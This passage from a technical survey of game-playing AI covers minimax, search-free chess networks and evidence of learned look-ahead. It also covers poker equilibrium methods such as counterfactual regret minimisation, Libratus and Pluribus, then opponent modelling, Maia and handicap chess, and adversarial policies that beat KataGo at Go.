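The guarantee would also hold in games that are not zero-sum, but it could be a poor goal there. A shopkeeper who planned by minimax would never open the shop, because the worst possible customer is a robber. In a zero-sum game, this caution loses nothing against a perfect opponent, who can hold the program to its minimax value. Bargains and threats are also useless in a zero-sum game, because no outcome benefits both sides or hurts both sides. Any move that hurts the opponent helps the program, which should play the move rather than threaten it.

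Minimax may not gain as much as possible against a weak opponent. R would bring 9 against someone who always missed the better reply, but choosing R for that reason requires predicting the mistake. Minimax's guarantee also depends on exact values. Chess programs have these in endgames with at most six or seven pieces, where stored tables give the best move. Elsewhere the values are estimates, and people have beaten strong Go programs by steering them into positions that the programs misjudge.

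### Strong chess without an explicit search

AlphaZero's training compresses the results of search into a network, which raises the question of how well such a network would play without search. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested this at large scale in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They collected 10 million human games and had Stockfish estimate the winning chances of every legal move in every position, 15.3 billion estimates in all. They trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict these estimates. To play, the program uses the network to estimate the winning chances of each legal move and picks the move with the highest estimate, without following any continuation.

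The network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which Ruoss and colleagues called grandmaster level. Memorization can't explain this rating, since nearly every game soon reaches a position that was not in the training data. But in a tournament of programs, the network's rating was only 2299. Miłosz and colleagues avoid the word "grandmaster" for such networks, because ratings from fast online games are well above those from ordinary tournaments and nobody has tested the networks at slow time limits.

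Without search, the program also had trouble finishing won games. When several moves seemed certain to win, it could switch between winning plans from one move to the next and make no progress. To prevent this, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose among the top five moves whenever all of them scored above 99%. Stockfish had done the rest of the search before the first game, using about 8,864 days of computing time to produce the training estimates.

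Networks for play without search have improved since then. Monroe and colleagues' network, which divides its processing among the board's 64 squares, reached 2374 on the same tournament scale with a single evaluation per move, using less than a fiftieth of the computation. Miłosz and colleagues found that this network solved 99.9% of forced checkmates in one move and 58.0% of those in five. They also trained a copy on puzzles alone. This raised its accuracy on a large puzzle set from 93.9% to 96.8% but lowered its rating in full games by about 258 points, so puzzle accuracy is an imperfect measure of how well a network plays.

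Adding search still makes the same networks much stronger. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) measured this for a program trained on a small budget, and Ruoss and colleagues measured it for AlphaZero and Leela.

| Program | Network's first choice | With tree search | Simulations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 2470 | 400 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2858 | 400 |
| Small-budget program | 1658 | 3251 | 100,000 |

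The last row uses a different rating scale from the other two, so only the gains within each row are meaningful. The returns also diminish with more search. For the small-budget program, going from 10,000 to 100,000 simulations added only 137 points.

### Look-ahead inside the network

A network that plays without a search program might still look ahead within its calculations. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for this in Leela's policy network, which proposes moves. They chose about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. In one, White gives up a knight, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook delivers checkmate. To look ahead here, the network would need some internal record of the rook's move before it chose the knight's.

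For each position, Jenner and colleagues made a slightly altered copy in which the winning move no longer worked. They ran the network on both versions and copied its internal activity for one square from the altered run into the original one. Copying the activity for the square where the third move would land, such as the rook's destination, did unusual damage. On average, it reduced the odds of the correct first move by the equivalent of a drop in probability from 50% to 13%.

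They also found a component that often carried information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Cutting that single connection had a large effect in more than a tenth of the puzzles. Finally, they trained a simple model to predict the third move from the network's internal activity. It predicted the right square 92% of the time, compared with 15% for an untrained network.

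This established that a network can learn some look-ahead without anyone programming it. But the puzzles favoured the finding, and the experiments followed only one line of play, so they did not show the network comparing alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work on both points. Cruz found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, which were weaker the further ahead the move was. In positions with two good plans, disrupting the later move of one plan often made the network favour the other. Cruz could not determine whether this was true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

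Look-ahead inside a network does not necessarily decide its move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reads off the move that Leela's network would have played if its calculation had stopped at each of its 15 layers. In 8,648 puzzles, the right move ranked first at an intermediate layer but not in the final output. The signs of look-ahead were still present in these puzzles, and 87% of the solutions involved a sacrifice. Later layers shifted towards safe moves, and when the network was adjusted to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. An explicit search also solved them, given enough simulations. Such a network only partly fits the definition of consequentialist planning, because it can forecast a winning outcome and still choose another move out of something closer to habit.

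Language models can also search in text. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* trained a model to write out a minimax search within a single response. It also connected a model to an ordinary tree search, where 100 simulations per move added 68 rating points in chess. But a written plan is by itself weak evidence that the model looked ahead. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) describes a model trained on small board games that chose the best move on a 3×3 board while stating that the board had two Os and one empty square, when it actually had one O and six empty squares.

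### The opponent inside the network

These experiments also give some indication of how a chess network represents its opponent. Jenner and colleagues found that the square of the opponent's reply mattered much less than the square of the network's own next move. They suggested that the reply in these puzzles is usually obvious, or that removing the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move look worse. Cruz could read the opponent's moves from the network's activity but found that they had no significant direct effect on the network's choice.

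*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines one decision in more detail. White could give checkmate by taking a pawn on h7, which Black's rook did not defend. One feature in the network marks the squares that an opposing rook defends along its row. When the researchers switched this feature on at h7, the probability of the checkmating move fell from 28.8% to 9.3%. In this case, the network took the opponent into account by representing which squares were defended.

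One traced decision can't show that a network never represents anything more about an opponent. But the version of Leela that Jenner and colleagues and Cruz studied receives only the current position as input, so it has no information about who is playing or how they have played before.

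## Poker: hidden information and bluffing without a model of the other player

Minimax can guarantee its result in chess because both players see the whole board. In poker, each player holds cards that the other can't see, and good play requires bluffing, or betting on a weak hand as though it were strong. The first programs to beat top professionals bluffed routinely, although they contained no description of the people they were playing.

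### Information sets

An information set is a group of positions that the player to move can't tell apart. *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) illustrates the idea with Kuhn poker, a game with three cards numbered 1 to 3. Two players each put one chip in the pot and take one card, and each can then pass or bet one more chip. A player who holds the 2 and faces a bet may be up against the 1 or the 3. Calling wins two chips against the 1 and loses two against the 3, but the player has to act the same way in both positions.

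A policy for such a game gives the probability of each action at each information set, because the player cannot tell apart the positions within a set. Kuhn poker has 24 positions in which a player must act, grouped into 12 information sets of two positions each.

### A bluff worked out

Suppose the pot holds 1 chip. One player, the bettor, has a card that is certain to win or certain to lose, with equal chances, and the other player, the caller, can't see which. The bettor can check, which means showing the cards without betting, or bet 1 chip. After a bet, the caller can fold and give up the pot, or call by adding 1 chip, and then the better card takes everything. The bettor's gain in chips is:

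| Bettor's card | Check | Bet, caller folds | Bet, caller calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Loser | 0 | 1 | −1 |

If the bettor always checks, the average gain is 0.5. Betting the winner is never worse than checking it, so the bettor should always bet it. The difficult decision is whether to bet the loser. If the bettor never bets it, a bet reveals that the bettor holds the winner, so the caller can fold to every bet and hold the average at 0.5. If the bettor always bets it, the caller can call every time, and the average is again (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5.

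Let b be the probability of betting with a loser, so that there are on average b bets with a loser for every bet with a winner. Calling loses 1 chip against a winner and gains 2 against a loser, so calling and folding are equally good when 2b = 1, or b = 1/2. Let c be the probability that the caller calls. A bluff gains 1 chip when the caller folds and loses 1 when the caller calls, so bluffing and checking are equally good when (1 − c) − c = 0, or c = 1/2.

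At these odds, a winner earns 1 or 2 chips equally often, for an average of 1.5, and a loser averages 0. The bettor therefore averages 0.75 of the pot overall. The next table shows this average for three rates of bluffing.

| Bettor bets the loser | Caller always folds | Caller always calls |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Half the time | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Always | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Bluffing half the time earns the bettor an average of 0.75 whatever the caller does, and calling half the time holds the bettor to that average, so the two strategies are in equilibrium. The table also gives the exploitability of the other strategies, which is how much more a perfectly prepared opponent could gain against them than against equilibrium play. Never bluffing has an exploitability of 0.25, because a caller who expects it can reduce the bettor's average from 0.75 to 0.50.

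The size of the pot, the size of the bet and the odds of the cards alone determine how often to bluff and how often to call. With a bet of 2 chips, the bettor should bluff two-thirds of the time and the caller should call a third of the time, and a different bet gives different frequencies. The calculation does not include whether the caller is timid, tired or easily fooled.

Bluffing doesn't require the caller to have a false belief about the bettor's habits. In equilibrium, one bet in three is a bluff, and a caller who knows this still can't do better. A confidence trick, by contrast, usually fails once the victim knows how it works. The calculation depends on what the caller can see and on the assumption that the caller wants chips, but the rules of the game supply both. The caller is an assumed opponent, like the opponent in a chess program's search.

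### Why a position has no value of its own

A chess program can stop its search at some depth and estimate the value of the position it has reached. In poker, this can fail even when the estimates are perfect. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Sandholm and Amos, 2018) demonstrates the problem with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which any win involving scissors counts double. The equilibrium is to play rock and paper 40% of the time each and scissors 20%. Against an opponent who does this, all three moves are worth 0 on average. For example, rock loses 1 against paper 40% of the time and wins 2 against scissors 20% of the time.

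A program that looks one move ahead using these values finds 0 after rock, paper or scissors, so the values give no basis for choosing the 40/40/20 mixture over playing rock every time. But if the program always plays rock, the opponent can switch to paper and win every round. The value of 0 was correct only while the program played the right mixture. Similarly, a bluff in the betting game gains 1 chip or loses 1 depending on how the caller responds, and the caller's best response depends on how often the bettor bluffs.

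Brown and colleagues fix this by letting the opponent choose, at the edge of the search, among several strategies for the rest of the game. The opponent must choose the same strategy in all positions that it can't tell apart. In the example, one of these strategies could be always playing paper, so the search would give constant rock a value of −1 instead of 0. With enough strategies to choose from, any solution to the shortened game is part of an equilibrium of the full game. In poker, fewer than ten were enough for strong play.

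### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Solving equations like the two for b and c becomes impractical in a large game, so poker programs approach an equilibrium gradually through self-play. The method builds on regret matching, which the economists Hart and Mas-Colell introduced in 2000. An action's regret is how much more the player would have gained from it than from the action they chose. Suppose a player in ordinary rock-paper-scissors chooses rock and loses 1 to paper. Paper would have drawn and scissors would have won 1, so the regrets are 0 for rock, 1 for paper and 2 for scissors.

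The player adds up each action's regrets over all rounds to get a total R(a), and next chooses action a with probability

σ(a) = max(R(a), 0) / the sum of max(R(a′), 0) over all actions a′

If no total is positive, all actions get equal probability. In Neller and Lanctot's example, the second-round probabilities of rock, paper and scissors are 0, 1/3 and 2/3. The player then chooses scissors and loses to rock. This adds regrets of 1, 2 and 0, so the totals are 1, 3 and 2, and the third-round probabilities are 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3.

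Counterfactual regret minimisation does this at every information set of a longer game. It multiplies each regret by the probability that the deal and the other player's choices would lead the game to that point, leaving out the probabilities of the player's own choices. In the betting game, the program plays both sides and starts by giving every available action at each information set the same probability.

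- **Round 1.** With a winner, betting is worth 1.5 and checking 1, and the current mixture is worth 1.25. The regret for betting is 0.25, which the program multiplies by the 1/2 chance of a winner to get 0.125. With a loser, both actions are worth 0 and there is no regret. The caller faces a winner in a quarter of all deals and a bluff in another quarter, so calling is worth 2/4 − 1/4 = 0.25. Folding is worth 0 and the mixture 0.125, which gives calling a regret of 0.125 and folding −0.125.
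- **Round 2.** The bettor now always bets the winner, and the caller always calls. A bluff loses 1 and checking a loser loses nothing, so the regrets with a loser are −0.25 for betting and 0.25 for checking. The caller gains as much from bluffs as it loses to winners, so its totals stay the same.
- **Round 3.** The bettor has stopped bluffing but the caller still always calls, which costs an average of 0.5 a deal. Folding gains 0.5 of regret, and the caller's totals become 0.125 for calling and 0.375 for folding.

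| Round | Bets the winner | Bets the loser | Calls a bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 3 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 4 | 100% | 0% | 25% |

In round 5 the caller stops calling altogether, and in round 7 the bettor resumes bluffing because bluffs have become profitable. The two sides keep reacting to each other. Neller and Lanctot emphasise that the average strategy over all rounds approaches an equilibrium, while the latest strategy may be far from it. This convergence is guaranteed only in two-player zero-sum games. The program learns to bluff without any record of a real player because it plays both sides of every hand.

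### Solving part of the game

Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, in which players can bet any amount they have, contains about 10^161 decision points. Programs therefore first solve a simplified version that treats similar hands and similar bets as the same. The result is a rough strategy for the whole game, called a blueprint. During play, a program can use subgame solving, a more detailed search of the part of the game it has reached.

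A poker program, unlike a chess program, can't ignore the positions it didn't reach. Brown and Sandholm (2017) use a coin game to explain why in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*. One player, the holder, sees how a coin has landed and can sell it or play on. The holder gains $0.50 by selling if the coin landed heads and loses $0.50 if it landed tails. If the holder plays on, the other player guesses the side, and the holder loses $1 if the guess is right and wins $1 if it is wrong.

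The guesser's best strategy is to say heads 25% of the time and tails 75%. Playing on is then worth $0.50 to the holder with heads and −$0.50 with tails, the same as selling, so the holder breaks even on average. If the sale prices were swapped, the guesser should say heads 75% of the time. The guessing part of the game would be the same, but its solution would change because it depends on the sale prices even when the holder doesn't sell.

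One shortcut, which Brown and Sandholm call unsafe subgame solving, is to assume that the holder has followed the blueprint so far. In a rough blueprint for their example, the holder plays on with three-quarters of heads and half of tails. The coin is then heads 60% of the time when the guesser has to choose, so a search based on this assumption leads the guesser to always guess heads. A holder who noticed could sell every heads and play on with every tails, making $0.75 on average.

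A safe method considers every hand the opponent could have held. For each hand, the search gives the opponent an imaginary choice between entering the subgame and taking what that hand could have earned against the blueprint. In the coin game, the blueprint let the opponent earn $0.50 with tails. Always guessing heads would let the opponent earn $1 with tails by entering, so the search rejects that strategy because it leaves the guesser worse off. The blueprint is always available as a solution, so an exact search can't make the program more exploitable.

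### Libratus

*Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) describes Libratus, a program that combined these methods. Libratus played its blueprint in the first two betting rounds, where the simplified game was very detailed. From the third round on, it solved subgames as it reached them. If the opponent made a bet that the simplified game had left out, Libratus solved a new subgame that included the bet instead of rounding it to a nearby amount.

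In smaller versions of poker, where exploitability can be calculated exactly, safe subgame solving cut it by more than a factor of four in every test. Unsafe solving did even better in one test but increased exploitability nearly tenfold in another. In the full game, Libratus's raw blueprint lost to Baby Tartanian8, the previous leading program, by a margin within the range of chance, but Libratus won clearly with the full search.

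In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four professionals who specialised in the two-player game. It won by an average of 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands, where a big blind is the larger of the compulsory bets that start a hand. It also finished ahead of each professional.

Libratus used some information about its opponents. Each night, it looked for bet sizes that the professionals had used often and that were far from any in its blueprint. It computed responses to some of them, which left fewer gaps in the next day's blueprint. An opponent model, by contrast, is an estimate from evidence of how a particular player will act, which a program can use to exploit that player's mistakes. Most of the nightly repairs would have worked equally well against anyone. Brown and Sandholm acknowledge that one kind of repair could count as exploitative, because it assumed that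 the opponent would use a particular bet size. Libratus used those repairs only against opponents who chose that size most of the time.

### Fog of War chess

In 2025, Brian Hu Zhang and Tuomas Sandholm applied equilibrium search to Fog of War chess, a game with far more hidden information. Players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to, and they win by capturing the king. Their program, Obscuro, won 97 of 100 games against people of varying strength, then beat the top-ranked human player by 16 games to 4 (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026, *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*).

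The safe methods used in poker need a list of every situation that the players can't jointly rule out. The list depends on what each player knows about what the other knows, and so on. In two-player hold'em, it has at most about 1.6 million combinations of cards. In Fog of War chess, it can exceed 10^18 positions, so Obscuro uses only part of it. Obscuro drops a position if it can deduce that the opponent can deduce that Obscuro has ruled the position out.

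Before each move, Obscuro lists the positions consistent with what it has observed, about 17,000 on average, and samples up to a few hundred. It builds a search tree from these and from its previous calculations, then alternates between computing an approximate equilibrium and extending the tree. It evaluates positions at the edge of the tree with Stockfish's estimates, which are calculated as if both players could see the whole board. Fixed values of this kind fail in rock-paper-scissors, and leaving out positions can also, in theory, make play worse. The evidence that Obscuro plays well therefore comes from its results, not from a theoretical guarantee.

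Obscuro has to vary its moves. An opponent who could predict all of them would in effect be playing ordinary chess, while Obscuro would still be playing in the fog. Over 10,000 games against itself, it opened as White with the queen's pawn about 66% of the time and the queen's bishop's pawn about 30%.

It also bluffs. In one of these games, White captured with a bishop on a square that Black was defending. Black's queen could have taken the bishop safely, but Black couldn't see where White's queen was. If White's queen had been on its starting square, it would have recaptured, and Black would have lost a queen for a bishop.

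To find such moves, Obscuro needs to represent what its opponent can see and what the opponent can infer about Obscuro's knowledge. It works this out from the rules and the moves so far. Zhang and Sandholm write that the program "does not know or attempt to model the opponent", and note that a program designed to exploit weak players might beat such players more reliably.

### Training during play

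Obscuro can list the positions it has to consider, but in some games even one player's information set is too large to list. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) replaces the explicit search tree with further training. When the program has to make a decision, it plays many simulated continuations and adjusts its neural network to suit that part of the game. A second network generates histories that fit what the program has observed. A small temporary network makes the opponent's imaginary choice between entering the subgame and taking the payment.

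They also tested a simpler precaution, which penalises the program for moving away from its blueprint. They proved that the penalty limits how far the strategy can move, and that the limit is smaller when the penalty is stronger or the blueprint is less exploitable. The penalty allows many training steps per decision, whereas Ataraxos, a program that plays the board game Stratego better than any human, takes only one.

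In Battleship, programs that trained during play won over 80% of games against programs that did not. The opponents used the same amount of extra computing time to improve their general strategy. They also came from separate training runs, so the programs that trained during play couldn't benefit from having their opponents' networks. In small games, the extra training greatly improved weak blueprints but sometimes made the best ones slightly more exploitable, because the simulations contain random errors.

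Kubicek and colleagues reset the network to its blueprint after every game, since changes suited to one situation could worsen play in others. The program therefore learns intensively during a game but carries nothing over to the next, so it also loses any changes that might have been specific to the opponent.

### Pluribus and games with more than two players

These guarantees apply only to two-player zero-sum games. In such a game, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy can't lose by the opponent departing from theirs, because the opponent can't gain by it. With three players, one player's mistake can move chips from a second player to a third, so the second can end up with less than the equilibrium payoff even if they played their equilibrium strategy.

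Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, illustrate another difficulty with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which several players each choose a point on a ring and try to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If each player works out a different equilibrium and takes their place in it, two of them may end up side by side. This problem can't arise in a two-player zero-sum game, because any equilibrium strategy for one player is in equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other.

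Finding an equilibrium is also much harder with more players. For six-player poker, Brown and Sandholm therefore aimed to beat strong human players consistently instead of finding an equilibrium. Their program, Pluribus, computed a blueprint by self-play in eight days on a single 64-core server, which they estimated cost about $144.

After the first betting round, Pluribus usually searched for a better strategy than its blueprint. Where the search stopped, it let each player choose among four continuations: the blueprint and three versions of it that folded, called or raised more often. A plan that worked only if everyone kept to the blueprint would therefore score badly. Before acting, Pluribus also worked out what it would do with every hand it might hold, then looked up the action for its actual hand. This kept it from betting only when its cards were good, in which case the other players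 would have known to fold.

In the main test, Pluribus played 10,000 hands with five professionals at a time, from a group of 13 who had each won more than $1 million at poker. After a statistical correction for luck, it won an average of 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 2.5. In another 10,000 hands, two professionals each played alone against five copies of Pluribus, and the copies won an average of 3.2 big blinds per 100 hands. The copies couldn't collude, because none had information about who the other players were.

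The professionals in the main test kept the same aliases for all 12 days, so they could study each player's habits. Pluribus played a fixed strategy that did not adapt to its opponents' habits.

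## Predicting and exploiting a particular opponent

An opponent model, which estimates from evidence how a particular agent will act, can be written as a rule

σ̂(a | s, D)

that gives the probability of action a in situation s, given a record D of evidence about that agent or about others like them. An assumed opponent has no such record.

### Five grades of opponent modelling

The table orders the ways of representing another player by how much they include about that player.

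| Grade | What the program represents | Programs described so far |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | The reply that is worst for the program | Minimax chess programs, proof-number search |
| Equilibrium player | A player who could gain nothing by changing strategy | AlphaZero, Libratus, Obscuro and, loosely, Pluribus |
| Estimated policy | How often this player, or players like them, choose each action | Libratus's nightly repairs, in part |
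| Estimated beliefs and aims | What this player thinks and wants, and the actions that follow from it | None |
| Planned influence | How the program's own actions will change the player's beliefs, aims or habits | None |

Route finders and most provers are not on the scale, because no other agent acts in their searches. Some provers add a challenger, which would count as a worst-case opponent even though it doesn't represent a real agent. Chess networks that play without search inherit the assumption about the opponent behind their training data. That opponent is a worst case if the data came from Stockfish, and an approximate equilibrium player if it came from self-play. Obscuro does not reach the fourth grade, because it would attribute the same knowledge to its opponent no matter who was playing.

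### A trap

Suppose a chess program can choose between two moves. The safe move leads to a position worth 0.5, on a scale where a win is worth 1 and a loss 0. The risky move wins if the opponent misses one reply, and loses otherwise. In past games, 90% of players at this opponent's level missed that reply.

Minimax values the risky move at 0, its worst outcome, and plays safe. A program that assumes an equilibrium player also plays safe, since such a player would find the reply. A program with an opponent model values the risky move at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 and sets the trap. This is the better choice whenever the opponent's true rate of missing the reply is above 50%. Against someone who misses it only 30% of the time, the trap is worth 0.3, which is 0.2 less than the safe move.

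The 90% figure doesn't explain why players make the mistake. Suppose the program could infer that they miss the reply because they expect an attack on the other side of the board. It could then predict that a player who recognized that no such attack was coming would find the reply, even if it had no record of such a game. It could also create the false expectation itself. If only 40% of players would miss the reply now, but 90% would miss it after a feint on the other side, the program should feint first, provided the feint doesn't weaken its position.

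A program could find the same feint without representing beliefs. If its estimate of the opponent's policy takes recent moves as input, it may reflect that people miss this reply more often after a threat elsewhere. An ordinary search would then choose the feint because it scores best. A successful feint is therefore weak evidence that a program models a mind.

### Learning from an opponent's play

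When everything in a game is visible, a program can model its opponent by counting the opponent's actions. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2025) describes the standard method. The program starts with the same small count for every action, adds 1 to an action's count each time the opponent chooses it, and predicts actions in proportion to their counts. Suppose the counts in rock-paper-scissors start at 1, and the opponent plays rock six times, paper twice and scissors once. The program then predicts rock with probability 7/12, paper with 3/12 and scissors with 2/12. Its best response is paper, which gains 7/12 − 2/12 = 5/12 a round on average if the model is right. If the opponent's probabilities never change, the estimates approach them.

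Counting fails in poker because a fold ends the hand with the cards still hidden, so the program has no way to determine which count to increase. It can instead use Bayesian inference, which compares how likely each possible strategy was to produce the observations. In the betting game from the poker section, suppose the program is the caller and assigns equal probability to two kinds of bettor. Both kinds bet every winner, but a cautious bettor bets 20% of losers and a wild one bets 80%. Half the cards are winners, so a cautious bettor bets on 60% of hands and a wild one on 90%.

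After a single bet, the probability that the bettor is wild rises from 0.5 to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6, even if the program folds and never sees the card. The bettor's expected rate of betting losing cards is then 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 20% = 56%. Calling is profitable when this rate is above 50%, so the program should call the next bet. If it had called the first bet and seen a losing card, the probability of a wild bettor would have risen to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8. Folding avoids the risk of losing a chip but gives the program less information about the bettor.

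A real player could be using any of infinitely many strategies, so a program can't consider them all. The most successful earlier method, Bayesian Best Response, samples a few strategies before the match and then predicts a mixture of them, weighted by how well each fits the opponent's observed play. Ganzfried proved that this method can fail to learn the strategy of an opponent who never changes it. Suppose the opponent plays rock 80% of the time, and the sampled strategies play it 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. No mixture of them can give rock a probability above 50%, however long the match lasts.

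The method can fail even when the right mixture is available. In another of Ganzfried's examples, the opponent plays rock, paper and scissors equally often, and an equal mixture of the three samples would match this exactly. But Bayesian inference concentrates weight on the single sample that fits best, because a small advantage in fit compounds over many rounds. After 300 rounds with equal numbers of each move, the best-fitting sample, which plays rock only 20% of the time, has about 600 times the weight of the next best, so the model relies almost entirely on that sample and its predictions stay wrong.

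Ganzfried's replacement searches all possible strategies for the most probable one. The problem's mathematical form guarantees that any local optimum is also global. The method converges on the opponent's true strategy only if the program keeps collecting informative observations, and playing the best response to the current model doesn't guarantee that it will. For example, a player who decides to fold to every bet stops seeing the bettor's hidden cards.

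In tests on Kuhn poker, each method played 3,000 hands against each of 100 random opponents. By the end, the new method was earning an average of $0.573 a hand, against $0.557 for Bayesian Best Response and $0.576 for a player who knew the opponent's strategy from the start. The equilibrium strategy best suited to each opponent earned only $0.173. Even the flawed Bayesian Best Response captured about 95% of the possible gain over that equilibrium strategy in this small game.

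### Limiting the cost of exploitation

A program usually has to make itself exploitable to exploit an opponent. In the betting game, betting every loser raises the bettor's average from 0.75 to 1.00 chips against a caller who always folds, but lowers it to 0.50 if the caller switches to calling every bet. Betting three-quarters of losers would earn 0.875 against the folder and 0.625 against the caller, so both the possible gain and the possible loss are half as large.

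Larger games can offer a better trade-off between exploiting an opponent and being exploitable. The program can find a compromise, called a restricted Nash response, by solving an altered game in which the opponent follows the model with probability p and otherwise plays freely. Setting p to 0 gives equilibrium play, and setting it to 1 gives the best response to the model. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) measured the trade-off in Leduc hold'em, a small poker game often used in research. Against one opponent that made slight errors across many decisions, setting p to 0.5 achieved 46% of the best response's gain with 6% of its exploitability.

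*Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) defines safe exploitation as trying to profit from an opponent's mistakes while guaranteeing at least the value of the game on average. A program can do this by risking only what the opponent's mistakes have already given it. If those mistakes have been worth 2 chips on average, it can risk up to 2. In full-scale poker, programs have only approximate equilibrium strategies, which can't guarantee the game's exact value. Jeary and Turrini therefore measure safety relative to the worst payoff the program could get from its own approximate equilibrium strategy.

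Li and Huang's method sets a fixed limit on exploitability instead. The program counts the opponent's actions in groups of similar situations and acts only on differences from equilibrium that are too large to be chance. Its model uses the smallest difference consistent with the evidence. The program computes a restricted response from this model, calculates how much a perfect opponent could win against that response, and discards the response if that amount exceeds the limit. This check doesn't use the opponent model, so a mistaken model can reduce the program's gains but can't push its expected loss past the limit.

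Against 24 scripted opponents in Leduc, the method eventually gained 6.2 times as much as a more cautious one that waited for proof that exploitation would increase its winnings. The cautious method never tried to exploit any of the 12 opponents whose errors were small and spread out. A program that used the same model and mixed equilibrium play with a best response exceeded the budget by a factor of 13.6. The safety check requires searching the whole game, which is impossible in full-scale poker. In a larger version of Leduc, short matches often ended before the program had enough evidence to exploit its opponent.

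### Maia and handicap chess

Counting helps little in chess because most positions are new, so a program has to generalise from similar ones. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a set of neural networks, each trained to predict the moves of people at one rating level. Even the network for players rated 1900 correctly predicted 46% of the moves of players rated 1100, which matched the best result of Stockfish or Leela at any level. Adding tree search made Maia's predictions worse, although it makes chess programs stronger. One plausible reason is that search finds good moves that people overlook.

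*Maia-2* (2024) replaced the separate networks with a single network that takes both players' ratings as input and predicts moves better for almost every pairing of ratings. Both versions of Maia estimate a policy for a class of players. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) points out that Maia does not explicitly model the thinking behind a move, and reports a 25% improvement in prediction with a method that tries to model it.

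Handicap chess shows how such predictions can improve play. If a program starts without a rook, every move probably loses against perfect play, so minimax with exact values would rate all the moves equally and would not favor those that people find difficult. The forum post *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* reports that volunteers first gave Leela a "contempt" setting, which makes it treat the opponent as weaker, and later trained much stronger networks for specific handicaps.

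The resulting play is often objectively bad. An article on Lichess shows Leela retreating a knight to a worse square to avoid a trade, which a program of its own strength would probably punish. Grandmaster Matthew Sadler writes that playing the best moves matters much less in these games than keeping up the tension, even if that means giving up more pawns.

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that Leela, playing without a rook, won 39 games, drew 11 and lost 9 against grandmasters in the world's top 50. Most of these games gave each side three minutes plus two seconds a move. In games with 90 minutes a side, Leela's results against much weaker players corresponded to a rating about 600 points lower. People usually play about 500 points better at the slower speed, which accounts for most of the drop.

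### Adversarial attacks on KataGo

KataGo is an open-source Go program that learned by self-play, using a method similar to AlphaZero's. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs specifically to beat KataGo. The attacking program played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. Unlike AlphaZero, it searched the game tree by sampling moves from its opponent's network on the opponent's turns, so it had an almost exact model of KataGo's policy.

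The strongest attacker lures KataGo into forming a ring of connected stones, then captures the whole ring. It won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search. It also won 95.7% of games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations a move, which makes KataGo much stronger than the best human players, and 72% when it ran ten million. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The attacker loses to amateurs, so it wins by exploiting a weakness specific to KataGo and similar programs, not by playing Go well.

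An earlier attacker, which tricked KataGo into passing too soon, did much better with an accurate model of its opponent. Against KataGo with eight simulations a move, it won 88% of games when it simulated KataGo's full search, but only 15% when it used KataGo's network alone. Exploiting a weakness may, however, require a less accurate model than finding it. The ring attack also worked against other strong Go programs without further training, and human experts have learned to carry it out unaided.

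Perfect self-play would lead to an equilibrium, where no such attack could exist. KataGo's self-play evidently fell short of this, although the program was far stronger than any human. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) found a less severe gap in a program for Liar's Poker, a bluffing game. Opponents trained to exploit an early version won about 1 unit a round. Against later versions, this fell to about 0.25.

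Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new attackers against each. The table gives the attackers' win rates when the defending program ran 65,536 simulations a move.

| Defence | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Adding hand-picked ring positions to KataGo's training | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training attackers and defenders in turn | 42% |
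| Replacing KataGo's type of network with a transformer | 78% |

The first two defences worked well against attacks the program had met in training, including the original ring attack. New attackers found variants that people can easily handle but the program could not. After nine rounds of training, the program lost 81% of games at 512 simulations a move to a new attacker trained with less than 5% as much computation. At 4,096 simulations, the attacker's win rate fell to 4%, so the defence did make attacks harder. The transformer's failure suggests that the type of network did not cause the weakness. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likelier cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never explore the positions it misjudges.

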